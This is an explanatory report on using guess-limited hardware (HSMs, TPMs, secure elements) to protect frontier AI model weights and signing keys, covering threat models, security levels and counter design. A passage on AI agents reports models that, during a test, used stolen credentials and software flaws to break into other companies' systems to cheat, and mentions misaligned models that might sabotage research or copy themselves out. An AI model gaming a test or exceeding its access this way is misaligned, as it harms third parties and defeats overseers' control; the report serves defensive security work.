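# Guess-limited hardware key storage for frontier AI model weights and signing keys

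## What is being protected, and what a guess limit does

Guess-limited hardware key storage keeps a secret key inside a tamper-resistant device that counts wrong attempts to unlock it. After a set number of failures, the device imposes a delay, locks itself or erases the key. Phones, bank cards and cryptocurrency wallets work this way, which is why a PIN of a few digits can protect them.

The same kind of hardware could guard two assets of companies that build frontier AI models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day. The first is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The second is the signing keys, the private keys whose signatures make other machines accept a model, program or credential. As of October 2026, no developer appears to have published a design that protects frontier weights with a guess limit. Most of the evidence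 about guess limits therefore comes from consumer and banking devices, and only part of it applies to these assets.

### Weights and signing keys

Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that running a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that rate, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief who has the weights needs little else. RAND named computers to run the model on and knowledge of its architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which the thief might infer from the weights. The thief also avoids any usage rules and monitoring the developer applies to its own service.

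The owner of a model cannot recall or alter a stolen copy of its weights. The copy works as well as the original, and new passwords and encryption keys protect only the copies the owner still controls. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked", and pointed to press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

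Weights are discrete files, which helps the defender because a company can gather them on a few secured servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which sits in code, chat messages and people's heads. The two overlap a little, since access to the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to create them.

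A signing key protects the decision about what runs. It is the private half of a key pair. Its holder uses it to compute a signature over a file, and anyone with the public half can check that the file has not changed since. An AI company can sign its weight files so that a server rejects an altered model. It can also sign its inference code, the programs that load the model and answer requests. Chip makers sign the firmware of accelerators, the processors that do the model's arithmetic. Individual servers and accelerators also hold their own keys for attestation, in which the hardware signs a report stating what device it is and what software it is running.

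*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft of defences against the most capable states, relies on signatures at each of these hardware and code layers. Under the draft, accelerators that handle the most sensitive weights run only signed code, down to the small binaries for individual mathematical operations. They load firmware only if its signature matches a key that the manufacturer embedded in the chip, and they authenticate with an identity key from the same factory. The draft guards firmware so closely because firmware implements the other protections, and anyone who can change it can switch off memory isolation and attestation.

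An attacker can use a stolen signing key to get at the weights. With a key that signs code, the attacker can get servers to run a program that leaks them. With an attestation key, the attacker can pass off an ordinary computer as a protected one and receive keys meant for genuine hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a reference design for running models on protected hardware, therefore depends on the service provider's guarantee that the private key used for attestation has not leaked. A company can revoke a stolen signing key, which it cannot do with a stolen model, but only if it can reach every machine that trusts the key. This is much harder when the matching public key is permanently built into the chip.

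### Layered encryption

Encryption reduces the job of guarding terabytes of weights to the job of guarding a few dozen bytes. The usual arrangement has two layers of keys, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic use the common name for it, envelope encryption:

1. The company generates a random data key, typically 256 bits long, and encrypts the weight files with it.
2. A hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and performs cryptographic operations with them, encrypts the data key under a wrapping key that never leaves the HSM in readable form. The company can store the result, the wrapped data key, next to the encrypted files.
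3. The company deletes the readable data key and every readable copy of the weights that it does not need.
4. To load the model, a server sends the wrapped data key to the HSM. If the request passes the HSM's checks, the HSM decrypts the data key and returns it over a protected channel, and the server decrypts the weights in its own memory.

Using two keys is more complicated than using one, but HSMs are better suited to small inputs. At an assumed 10 megabytes per second, an HSM would need more than a day to decrypt one terabyte. With two layers, it handles only the data key, and the company can change the wrapping key by re-encrypting a few dozen bytes. Changing the wrapping key does not help if the data key itself has leaked. The company then has to re-encrypt the weights under a new data key, and the old key still decrypts any encrypted copy the attacker took earlier.

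The encrypted files can sit in ordinary cloud storage. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a design for running models on small devices outside data centres. The design assumes that an attacker will easily obtain the encrypted model, and secrecy depends entirely on a key that only an isolated part of the device's processor can read. It also uses authenticated encryption, which detects changes to the files. Without this, an attacker who could alter the encrypted files and observe the model's outputs might learn the weights. The evidence is from small devices, but the reasoning does not depend on model size.

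With layered encryption, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker no longer needs to know the key to decrypt the weights, only to have authorisation to use it. A good key service never leaks its keys, which prevents thefts that depend on stealing a key. But in their example, an attacker who takes over the administrator account at a cloud provider can grant himself permission to decrypt, and the service then decrypts the weights for him without releasing the wrapping key. The scheme also doesn't protect copies stored outside it, such as an unencrypted backup or a leftover file from the training run, which are as useful to a thief as the original.

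### Hardware that holds keys

Four kinds of hardware recur in designs for protecting keys and weights. They differ in computing power and in how well they protect secrets.

| Hardware | What it holds | What it computes | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware security module (HSM) | Wrapping keys and signing keys, often for a whole organisation | Encryption, decryption and signatures; some models also run custom programs | Servers and administrators with the right credentials |
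| Trusted Platform Module (TPM) | Keys for one computer, and measurements of the software it started | Signatures on attestation reports; decryption of small secrets | Software on that computer |
| Secure element | Keys and identities for one larger device | Key operations and, in many products, PIN checks | The device around it, through a narrow set of commands |
| Trusted execution environment (TEE) | Whatever program and data its user loads, including decrypted weights | Any program, up to running the model | The program inside; normally neither the operating system nor the machine's operator |

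The HSM is the oldest of these ideas. Smith and Weingart (1999), in *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor*, describe a high-end relative of it that IBM sold from 1997. The device was a plug-in card with its own processor, inside a package that sensed physical intrusion. It kept its most important secrets in a small battery-backed memory, which it erased almost instantly when the sensors detected tampering. Larger amounts of data could be stored in encrypted form outside the protected memory, even on the host computer's disk, and destroying the keys made that data unreadable. Layered encryption of weights uses the same arrangement. Smith and Weingart placed their card in the same family as chip cards, which are far cheaper but have much weaker physical protection and less computing power.

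Secure elements developed from the cheaper devices in that family. The DSC iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2024) sets requirements for certifying such parts under the international Common Criteria scheme. It covers hardware and firmware built to provision, protect and use keys and identities for a larger platform. Thiergart and colleagues propose putting a dedicated secure element inside each accelerator that handles protected weights, out of reach of the host computer.

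A TEE, by contrast, is a hardware-isolated area of a general-purpose processor. The operating system cannot normally read its memory, and debugging tools do not work on it. TPMs and TEEs are often used together. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a TPM records measurements of the startup process and the running program, and the hardware signs them as an attestation report. A service described as secure because "the keys are in hardware" could be using any of the four, which offer different protection.

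### Guessing against a file and guessing against a device

Suppose a person protects a key with a random six-digit PIN. There are 1,000,000 possible PINs, and the key's security depends on where an attacker can test them.

If a program derives a file's encryption key from the PIN alone, an attacker with a copy of the encrypted file can guess offline. He tries each PIN on his own computers, where nothing counts the failures. At an assumed thousand guesses a second, he can try all million PINs in under 17 minutes. The defender can make each guess slower to compute, but a million is still a small number of guesses for a computer.

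If the PIN unlocks a random key inside a device, and the device does the checking, the guessing is online. Say the device allows ten tries and then erases the key. The first guess fails with probability 999,999/1,000,000. Given that it failed, a different second guess fails with probability 999,998/999,999, and so on. When the ten fractions are multiplied, nearly everything cancels and 999,990/1,000,000 remains. The attacker therefore succeeds with probability

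10/1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000.

In general, *k* different guesses at a secret chosen uniformly at random from *N* possibilities succeed with probability *k*/*N*. The device cuts the number of guesses allowed from a million to ten, but it does not make the PIN itself any stronger.

The figure holds only under certain conditions. The PIN must be random, because an attacker can improve his odds against user-chosen PINs by trying popular ones first. The failure count must survive power cuts and tampering, because an attacker who can restore the device's earlier state (a rollback) gets his ten tries back. The device must also protect its contents from someone who opens it, because an attacker who copies a PIN-protected secret out of the chip can guess the PIN offline, without the limit. The figure is also for a single device, and an attacker has better odds if he can try many devices that each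 unlock the same asset.

A random 256-bit data key needs no guess limit. It has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, and a machine testing a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10<sup>51</sup> years to try them all. Someone who steals an encrypted weight file therefore can't feasibly guess its key. A guess limit matters where a short secret gives access to a long one, such as the PIN on an administrator's smart card or the passphrase that unlocks a backup of the wrapping key. Servers usually gain access by attestation instead of a PIN, so routinely loading a model may not involve a guessable secret.

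### Guess limits, use limits and rate limits

Guess limits, use limits and rate limits are easily confused. A guess limit caps wrong attempts to unlock a key. A use limit caps all operations with the key, including authorised ones. A rate limit caps operations in a given period and resets when the next period starts.

Guess limits, rate limits and use limits have different effects once an attacker has valid access. An intruder might take over a server that has permission to request signatures and go unnoticed for 60 hours over a weekend. He enters no wrong PIN, so a guess limit of ten does not stop him. A rate limit of five signatures an hour restricts him to 300. If the key also has a use limit with 40 operations left, he can make only 40 signatures. The drawback of this stricter control is that once he has used those 40, the company's own staff have none left.

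In this report, "rate limit" means a limit on key operations. Thiergart and colleagues use the term differently. They propose hardware that limits how fast data can leave the isolated networks where weights reside, so that copying out a huge file would take impractically long. That limit applies whether or not the thief ever uses a key.

Limiting the number of key operations doesn't protect weights unless the HSM can distinguish an attacker's request from a legitimate one. An attacker who has stolen the encrypted files needs the HSM to decrypt the data key only once, so a limit of one use is as useless as a limit of 40. A use limit is still useful for a signing key because each forgery requires another operation, so the limit caps the number of forgeries.

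### Why weights are harder to lock up than a signing key

A device can sign files without releasing its signing key. The server sends the device a short digest of the file, and the device computes the signature and returns only that. An intruder who controls the server can request signatures while he has access, but he cannot extract the key. Signing takes little enough computation for slow hardware to handle; the card that Smith and Weingart described in 1999 had a 66 MHz, 486-generation processor.

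Weights cannot stay inside such a small device. To produce each token, processors must read the model's parameters and multiply the input through them, and the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it, would in principle avoid exposing the weights, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it had not matured enough for the scale and speed of AI inference. The weights also stay exposed for a long time. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for disguising how weights are laid out in accelerator memory, points out that the same version of a model serves millions of requests unchanged, often across rented machines in many places.

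The hardware holding the wrapping key must eventually release the data key to the machines that run the model. After that, a guess limit on the wrapping key does not protect the weights those machines decrypt. The safety of the decrypted weights depends on whether the right machines received the key, which attestation is meant to verify, and on whether those machines keep the weights from leaving.

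The alternative is to protect the hardware that runs the whole computation. In 2024 RAND called for hardware, analogous to an HSM, that would secure weights while offering an interface for inference, but this is still only a plan. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, ranked a tamper-proof "secure weight module" eighth among the ten most important areas for the field to work on. Such a module would need far more physical protection than a key chip does. For accelerators, Thiergart and colleagues propose extending tamper protection to every place that holds readable weights, including the memory and the cores that do the arithmetic.

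## Deciding which thefts and misuses to defend against

Before a company buys key hardware, it needs to decide which attackers the hardware has to stop. Security engineers call the written result a threat model. It names the assets, the attackers and the routes by which an attacker could get from where he starts to what he wants. For weights and signing keys, a useful threat model answers four questions:

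1. Where is every copy of the asset? The list includes backups, checkpoints (saved versions from partway through training) and copies at outside firms.
2. What does the attacker start with? He might have only an internet connection, or he might have an employee's password, a job at the company or a server in his hands.
3. What must he not be able to do? Reading the weights, forging a signature and destroying a key are different harms.
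4. Which control stops him, and who can switch that control off?

The answers should be specific enough to test. For example, a company can hire testers to check the claim that "ten criminals who control one engineer's laptop cannot obtain readable weights within six months", while "the weights are secure" is too vague to test.

Different harms can call for opposite designs. A device that erases its key after ten wrong PINs stops a thief who is guessing, but it also lets a saboteur destroy the key by entering ten wrong PINs. Thiergart and colleagues want to keep critical assets available as well as secret and unaltered, so a company that follows their draft has to plan for both attackers.

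A guess limit suits a copy that is rarely needed much better than one that servers load every day. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" an internal prototype after its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026. No server needs to load a model in that state, so a device could keep the model's wrapping key locked behind a PIN for months.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

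The usual vocabulary for attacks on AI companies comes from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. The vectors range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them.

The experts scored how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each intended to stop the attacker class with the same number. The table shortens the attacker definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce.

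| Attacker | Comparable effort | Examples | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but more access | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
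| OC4 | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND offers the levels as a rough guide for security teams, not as a certification standard.

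A company can't reach a security level by buying one strong device, because spending on one category of attack doesn't make up for gaps in another. A thief who finds an unprotected copy of the weights has no reason to attack the HSM. But the chosen level affects which devices are good enough. From SL4 upwards, RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at critical points. By that standard, a failure counter in a server's ordinary software might be acceptable at SL3 but not at SL4.

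RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 security controls adapted from a US government catalogue, NIST Special Publication 800-53. The controls address 31 highly feasible attack vectors, and RAND designed them so that an organisation could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. They are meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, so a company that meets SL3 can't claim to keep out a leading intelligence agency.

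There is little public evidence of which security levels developers have reached. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or moving solidly into SL3. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, the group behind the SL5 draft. She stressed that the estimate was her own, and it is now more than a year old.

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker at the top of RAND's scale, with about 1,000 experts who spend years and up to $1 billion on an operation. Their main use case is a company close to fully automating its AI research. At that stage, they argue, a model's value comes increasingly from the research it does inside the company and less from serving customers. Besides the weights, their list of assets to protect therefore includes research code, model inputs (which an attacker could poison), and model outputs (which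 an attacker could use to train a copy).

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and the task force wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. SL3 is a more realistic target for a company buying key hardware in 2026. For now, the SL5 attacker matters mainly for decisions that take years to carry out, such as what to ask of chip makers.

### Six routes to a model or its keys

The table compares six routes to theft or misuse with the three controls that key hardware can offer or support. It assumes layered encryption with a random data key.

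| Route | Does a guess limit help? | Does a use limit help? | Does attestation help? | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying encrypted weight files | No | No | No | A random data key, stored elsewhere |
| Guessing a credential | Yes | Only by capping signatures after a correct guess | Yes, if the key also requires an approved machine | A guess limit and a random credential |
| Extracting a key from hardware | No | No | No | Tamper resistance |
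| Ordering the hardware to use its key | No | Yes for signatures, but hardly for weights | Yes, unless the attacker controls an approved machine | Strict permissions and a second person's approval |
| Reading decrypted weights from a running server | No | No | Partly, by checking the server's software before it gets the key | Isolation of the server |
| Copying the model's behaviour through its outputs | No | No | No | Limits on customers' requests |

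A guess limit mainly defends against guessing, which is common where credentials are weak. RAND cites Google Cloud figures that attribute nearly half of all security incidents on customers' accounts to weak passwords, and an analysis in which the 1,000 most common passwords made up 6% of all passwords. Hardware that chooses random PINs and counts failed guesses would remove much of this risk.

But many attackers don't need to guess. According to RAND, 57% of employees write passwords on sticky notes, and 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub contain unprotected secrets such as passwords. A guess limit doesn't stop someone who has found a password, because they enter it correctly the first time, just as its owner would.

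Checklists can hide the differences between ways of stealing a model. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide that matches controls to threats, lists encrypting the weights and restricting access to them as a control against model theft and model extraction. Model extraction often means reconstructing a model by querying it. Encryption stops a thief who has only the stored files, but not someone who sends queries, because the server has already decrypted the weights to answer them.

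People usually copy a model through its outputs by distillation, which means training a new model on the existing model's answers. The new model imitates the original but does not contain its weights. Key hardware is not involved in this process, however many questions the original model answers.

Defenders have to limit queries to the model instead. RAND's SL3 measures include a cap on how many requests a customer can make with the same credentials. The counter for that cap also needs protection. RAND warns that an attacker with a stolen employee account could reset it and continue distilling the model.

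### Attackers who start with access

Outsiders have to break in before they can read weights or send commands to an HSM. Insiders, cloud operators, chip suppliers and AI agents already have some of the access they need, so a threat model should treat each of them separately.

RAND puts a lone insider in the same class as a ten-person criminal group. The insider has less money and expertise but may already work with the weights, and the two cost about the same to defend against. SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. Some experts insisted that fewer people be authorised to access the weights, for example only the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. As a compromise, RAND proposes giving staff narrower interfaces that let them work with a model but not easily copy it. A guess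 limit adds little protection against insiders, because they know their own PINs.

A cloud operator owns the machines, employs the people who repair them and may also run the key service. If its administrators can change who has permission to use a key, a limit on wrong PINs does not stop them from using it. Attestation and TEEs help more, although physical attacks on TEEs weaken that protection. An honest operator can also be a danger if someone breaks into its systems.

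The other controls depend on hardware from chip suppliers, and a dishonest supplier could use its own keys to make a compromised chip pass attestation. Even an honest supplier might not promise the protection a customer needs, because the threat models for commercial AI accelerators exclude physical attacks, according to Thiergart and colleagues. RAND's SL5 measures would restrict a company to hardware that it develops itself or buys from an extremely reliable source.

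AI agents are systems in which a model plans and carries out actions, such as running code, with little human involvement. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. While taking a test, they used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to look for secret information that would let them cheat.

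OpenAI later added that its models had found and used publicly exposed credentials on other services. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that the company counted four accounts on four services. A guess limit would not have protected these credentials, because the models did not need to guess them.

Thiergart and colleagues class misaligned or compromised models as a distinct insider threat, since such a model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. Their first draft contains no measures specific to this threat, although they expect many of the defences against states to help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a less dramatic problem, in which an internal coding assistant with broad access shows employees information they don't have permission to see.

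For key hardware, a cautious company should assume that an agent can use any credential it can read. A PIN that a person types on the device's own keypad is safer in this respect than a password in a configuration file.

### Weight theft and distillation in 2025 and 2026

No theft of a complete set of frontier weights appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026, but this is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare. RAND notes that most sophisticated, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

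The closest confirmed case involves Fireworks AI, a US company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In a second breach on 23 October, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines. According to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), the intruders used the provider the next day to reach those machines and run their own program.

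The intruders who breached Fireworks AI reached model weights, among other data. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's notice, lists secrets, dataset fragments and unfinished model weights from a small number of customers. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese account, calls the weights incomplete, and UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* refers to "partially created" models. The intruders may therefore have reached part of a finished model or a checkpoint of one still in training. None of these accounts identifies a frontier model among those affected. The intruders used stolen credentials in one breach and came in through a supplier in the other, so a limit on wrong guesses would probably not have stopped either.

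The thieves seem to have mainly wanted access to models. 杨 describes the attack as LLMjacking, in which criminals steal credentials for AI services and resell the access while the victim pays for the computing. 林 cites research by Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant that put the cost of such fraud at up to $100,000 a day.

The security company Symantec observed the same kind of crime with a decoy AI server. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them scans for AI models, attempts to use stolen credentials or searches for exposed configuration files (Help Net Security, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, 2026). An LLMjacker can use a model but does not get a copy of it, and loses access once the owner cancels the credential or blocks access to the server from the internet.

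The best-known cases of large-scale distillation are allegations. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic can count exchanges in its own records, but outsiders can't easily check who controlled the accounts or what the account holders trained with the answers.

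If Anthropic's figures are right, the accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Many ordinary business customers would exceed that number, so a per-account cap low enough to stop the campaign would also have stopped them. The defender has to recognise that thousands of accounts belong together, which is a task for monitoring rather than key hardware.

### An administrator with valid credentials

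Suppose ten administrators can each ask an HSM to decrypt the data key for a company's best model. Each has a smart card with a random six-digit PIN, and each card locks after ten wrong tries. A thief who steals one card has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing its PIN. If he steals all ten, his chance of unlocking at least one is only about 1 in 10,000.

Then one of the administrators decides to sell the weights. He inserts his card and types the correct PIN, so the card records no failures. The HSM checks that he has permission, decrypts the data key and returns it. He has already copied the encrypted files, and he uses the key to decrypt them on his own computer. A use limit would not have stopped him either, because he needed only one operation.

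An outsider who had the administrator's card and PIN could do the same. RAND cites a breach at LastPass, a password-storage company, as an example of how attackers get such secrets. The intruders installed a program on an employee's personal computer that recorded his typing, then used his password to reach sensitive material.

If each of the ten administrators independently has a 1% chance per year of turning dishonest or losing control of his credentials, the chance that this happens to at least one of them in a given year is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6%. Whether the cards allow ten wrong tries or three matters little compared with that risk.

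The company gains far more by requiring two administrators to approve each decryption, a form of the multiparty authorisation that RAND includes in SL3. An attacker then needs at least two of the ten in the same year, and the probability of that is

1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.4%.

The improvement depends on the administrators being independent. Malware that infected all ten laptops would undo most of it, and so would a rule that let one administrator issue himself a second card.

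Attestation lets the HSM release the data key only to servers that run approved software, which excludes the administrator's own computer. But if he also maintains the list of approved software, he can approve a program that copies the weights out, so the company should give that job to other people.

Emergency access can defeat both protections. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of encryption and access control, certain people may have "break glass" access to all the relevant keys for administrative, legal or emergency reasons. RAND considers this access especially dangerous because it bypasses many other defences and because some of the departments that hold it have little technical knowledge. RAND's SL5 measures forbid alternative access and key retrieval systems, so a company that loses its keys cannot get them back.

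## Setting a limit on wrong guesses and making it hold

A guess limit caps the attacker's chance of finding the secret, and choosing the number takes only a little arithmetic. Enforcing it against someone who may have the device open on a workbench has proved harder. Some phones had a sensible limit of ten tries, but attackers could stop the counter from advancing or set it back.

### The chance of a correct guess

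If a secret is equally likely to be any of *N* values, an attacker who makes *q* different guesses will find it with probability *q*/*N*, as in the earlier PIN example. The table gives this probability for common PIN lengths and guess limits.

| Random PIN | 3 tries | 10 tries | 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.32% |
| 6 digits | 0.0003% | 0.001% | 0.0032% |
| 8 digits | 0.000003% | 0.00001% | 0.000032% |

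Adding one digit to the PIN lowers an attacker's chance of guessing it as much as cutting the limit from ten tries to one. A company that wants to reduce that chance should therefore lengthen the PIN first, because a very low limit mostly hurts people who mistype.

The formula changes when people choose their own PINs. Call the share of people who use the most common PIN *p*<sub>1</sub>, the share who use the next most common *p*<sub>2</sub>, and so on. The attacker does best by trying PINs in order of popularity, and *q* guesses then succeed with probability

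*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>*q*</sub>.

If all PINs are equally common, every term is 1/*N* and the sum is *q*/*N* again.

Ledger's *Threat Model* shows why PINs should be random. Ledger makes hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency. They accept PINs of four to eight digits and by default wipe their secrets after three wrong tries. Three tries at a random four-digit PIN succeed 0.03% of the time. But Ledger also mentions studies in which 10% of PINs were 1234. If that is right, an attacker who guesses 1234 first would succeed on that try 10% of the time, more than 300 times as often as with three tries at a random PIN. Lowering the limit to one try would barely help, because the attacker could still guess 1234. Having a machine pick the PIN at random would help much more.

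A short password needs a guess limit, but a random 256-bit secret doesn't, because nobody can feasibly guess it. Amazon's patent *Distributed passcode verification system* describes a device that mixes each password with a hardware secret, which can be drawn from at least 2<sup>256</sup> possible values. Someone who steals the database of mixed passwords can't test guesses against it without the device. Guessing passwords through the device is easier than guessing the hardware secret, so the device limits how many checks it will perform.

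A company can sometimes do without a guess limit by printing a random 256-bit recovery secret and keeping the paper in a good safe.

### One PIN on many devices

Now suppose a company sets the same random six-digit PIN on 2,000 devices, each of which allows ten wrong tries. An attacker who can reach all of them never has to repeat a guess. He tries ten PINs on one device and ten different PINs on the next, which gives him 20,000 guesses in total and a chance of

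20,000/1,000,000 = 2%.

If each device has its own random PIN, a single device withstands ten guesses with probability 0.99999. All 2,000 devices withstand ten guesses each with probability 0.99999<sup>2,000</sup>, or about 98.02%. The attacker therefore has about a 1.98% chance of opening at least one device, almost the same as before.

The attacker gains much more from finding a shared PIN, because it opens every device he hasn't already locked. He could even stop at nine guesses per device, which gives him a 1.8% chance of finding the PIN and opening all 2,000. With separate PINs, a lucky guess usually opens only one device. Separate PINs are a big improvement if each device guards something different, but they hardly help if every device can unlock the same model weights, because the attacker then needs to open only one.

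If *n* devices protect the same asset, the attacker's chance of success is at most *nq*/*N*. Keeping that chance below one in a million with 2,000 devices and ten tries each requires an *N* of at least 20 billion, which means an 11-digit PIN. With five devices, eight digits would be enough. Reducing the number of devices that can release a key is often easier than asking staff to type 11 digits.

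Attempts also add up across different ways into a single device. Apple's *Passcodes and passwords* explains that a Mac allows ten password attempts at the login window after it starts up. Someone who uses them up gets ten more by restarting into the Mac's recovery system, and then ten for each of three recovery mechanisms. A designer who counts only the attempts at the login window will underestimate *q*.

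### Inside a counter lockbox

Eldridge, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *One-Time Programs from Commodity Hardware*, give a precise model of a device with a guess limit. They call it a counter lockbox, a term they borrowed from Apple. It works as follows:

1. To create a lockbox, a program sends it a password and the number of wrong tries to allow, *A*.
2. The lockbox generates a random key *K* and returns it to the program. It stores what it needs to check a password and produce *K* again, and sets its failure count to zero.
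3. To get *K* back later, a program sends a password guess.
4. If the failure count has already reached *A*, the lockbox deletes its contents and reports that it has expired.
5. Otherwise it checks the guess. If the guess is right, it returns *K* and resets the count to zero. If the guess is wrong, it adds one to the count and returns nothing else of use.

A company could encrypt a backup of its wrapping key with *K*. A thief who copied the backup would then have to guess either *K*, which is hopeless, or the password, which he could guess only through the lockbox.

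The model treats each request as one indivisible event. A real chip performs the steps one after another, and an attacker who controls its power supply can stop it between any two of them. Suppose the chip checks a guess, finds it wrong, and only then writes the new count to permanent memory. An attacker who notices the failure quickly enough can cut the power before the chip writes the count. When the chip restarts, it has no record of the guess. The attacker can repeat this until he has tried every PIN.

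The solution is for the chip to add one to the count in permanent memory before it checks the guess, and to reset the count only if the guess is right. An attacker who cuts the power early uses up a try and learns nothing. An honest user whose battery dies at that moment also loses a try, but gets it back with the next correct entry. The chip must finish writing the new count before it checks the guess, because a count still in temporary memory is lost when the power is cut.

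Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes hardware that follows this order. The Secure Enclave is an isolated processor inside Apple's main chips. It combines the user's passcode with a secret number fused into the chip at the factory, and sends the result to a separate storage chip. The storage chip first raises its count. If the new count exceeds the limit, which is ten on an iPhone, it erases the lockbox. Otherwise it checks the value it received. If the value is correct, the storage chip returns random data that the Secure Enclave needs to unlock the user's files, and resets the count to zero.

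Resetting the count after a correct entry is convenient, but it allows a slow attack. If an administrator leaves a smart card in an office drawer every night, a dishonest colleague can make nine wrong guesses each evening, and the administrator will reset the count each morning by typing the correct PIN. Over 250 working days, the colleague gets 2,250 guesses without locking the card. That gives him a 0.2% chance of guessing a random six-digit PIN and a 22.5% chance of guessing a random four-digit one. The administrator could notice the attack if the card reader showed how many attempts had failed since the last login.

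### Computers, phones and recovery services

Manufacturers differ in how many tries they allow and what happens when those run out. The table uses settings from Microsoft's *Manage TPM lockout*, Apple, Eldridge and colleagues, and Tropic Square's *MAC-and-Destroy PIN Verification*, which describes the TROPIC01 secure element.

| Hardware | Wrong tries | At the limit | What keeps count |
|---|---|---|---|
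| TPM 2.0 in a Windows computer | 32 | The TPM refuses further tries until it has forgotten a failure, which takes 10 minutes | The TPM, with one count for all its keys |
| Recent iPhone | 10 | The storage chip erases the lockbox | The storage chip, with one count per lockbox |
| TROPIC01 | One per memory slot | No slot remains for another try | Nothing, because each try uses up a slot |
| Apple's Cloud Key Vault (as of 2022) | 10 | The HSM deletes the key | An HSM in Apple's data centre |

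The TPM's limit is the most forgiving of the four. *How the TPM mitigates dictionary attacks*, written for Windows 8, says Microsoft chose 32 failures so that customers would rarely lock themselves out, even while learning to type a new password. Microsoft told customers who did lock the TPM to wait two hours or log in another way. The newer setting cuts the wait to ten minutes, which is more convenient for users but lets an attacker guess 12 times as fast.

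A TPM keeps one count for all its keys because, according to Microsoft's *TPM fundamentals*, separate counts would not be technically practical. One correct entry doesn't reset this shared count. If it did, an attacker could create his own key with a password he knew, unlock it whenever the count got high, and keep guessing at someone else's key. This also stops the slow attack with the smart card, because the owner's daily logins don't erase the attacker's failures. Apple's storage chip can safely reset a count after a correct entry because each lockbox has its own.

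Someone also has to be able to unlock a locked TPM. Ubuntu's manual page for *tpm2_dictionarylockout(1)*, a Linux administration tool, describes commands to change the lockout settings and clear a lockout. An attacker who obtained the credential for those commands could clear the count every few dozen guesses, so the limit would slow the attack only slightly. A company should make that credential a long random value and store it away from the machine.

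TROPIC01 limits PIN guesses by using up a memory slot on each attempt instead of keeping a counter. Each attempt overwrites a slot with a new value that depends on the chip's own secrets. The chip then combines the slot's old contents with the new value, and the result is correct only if the PIN was correct. According to Tropic Square, writing and checking are a single step, so an attacker gains nothing by skipping part of it, and the attacker can't restore an overwritten slot. A practical product also needs to renew the slots after a correct PIN, or ordinary use would soon exhaust them.

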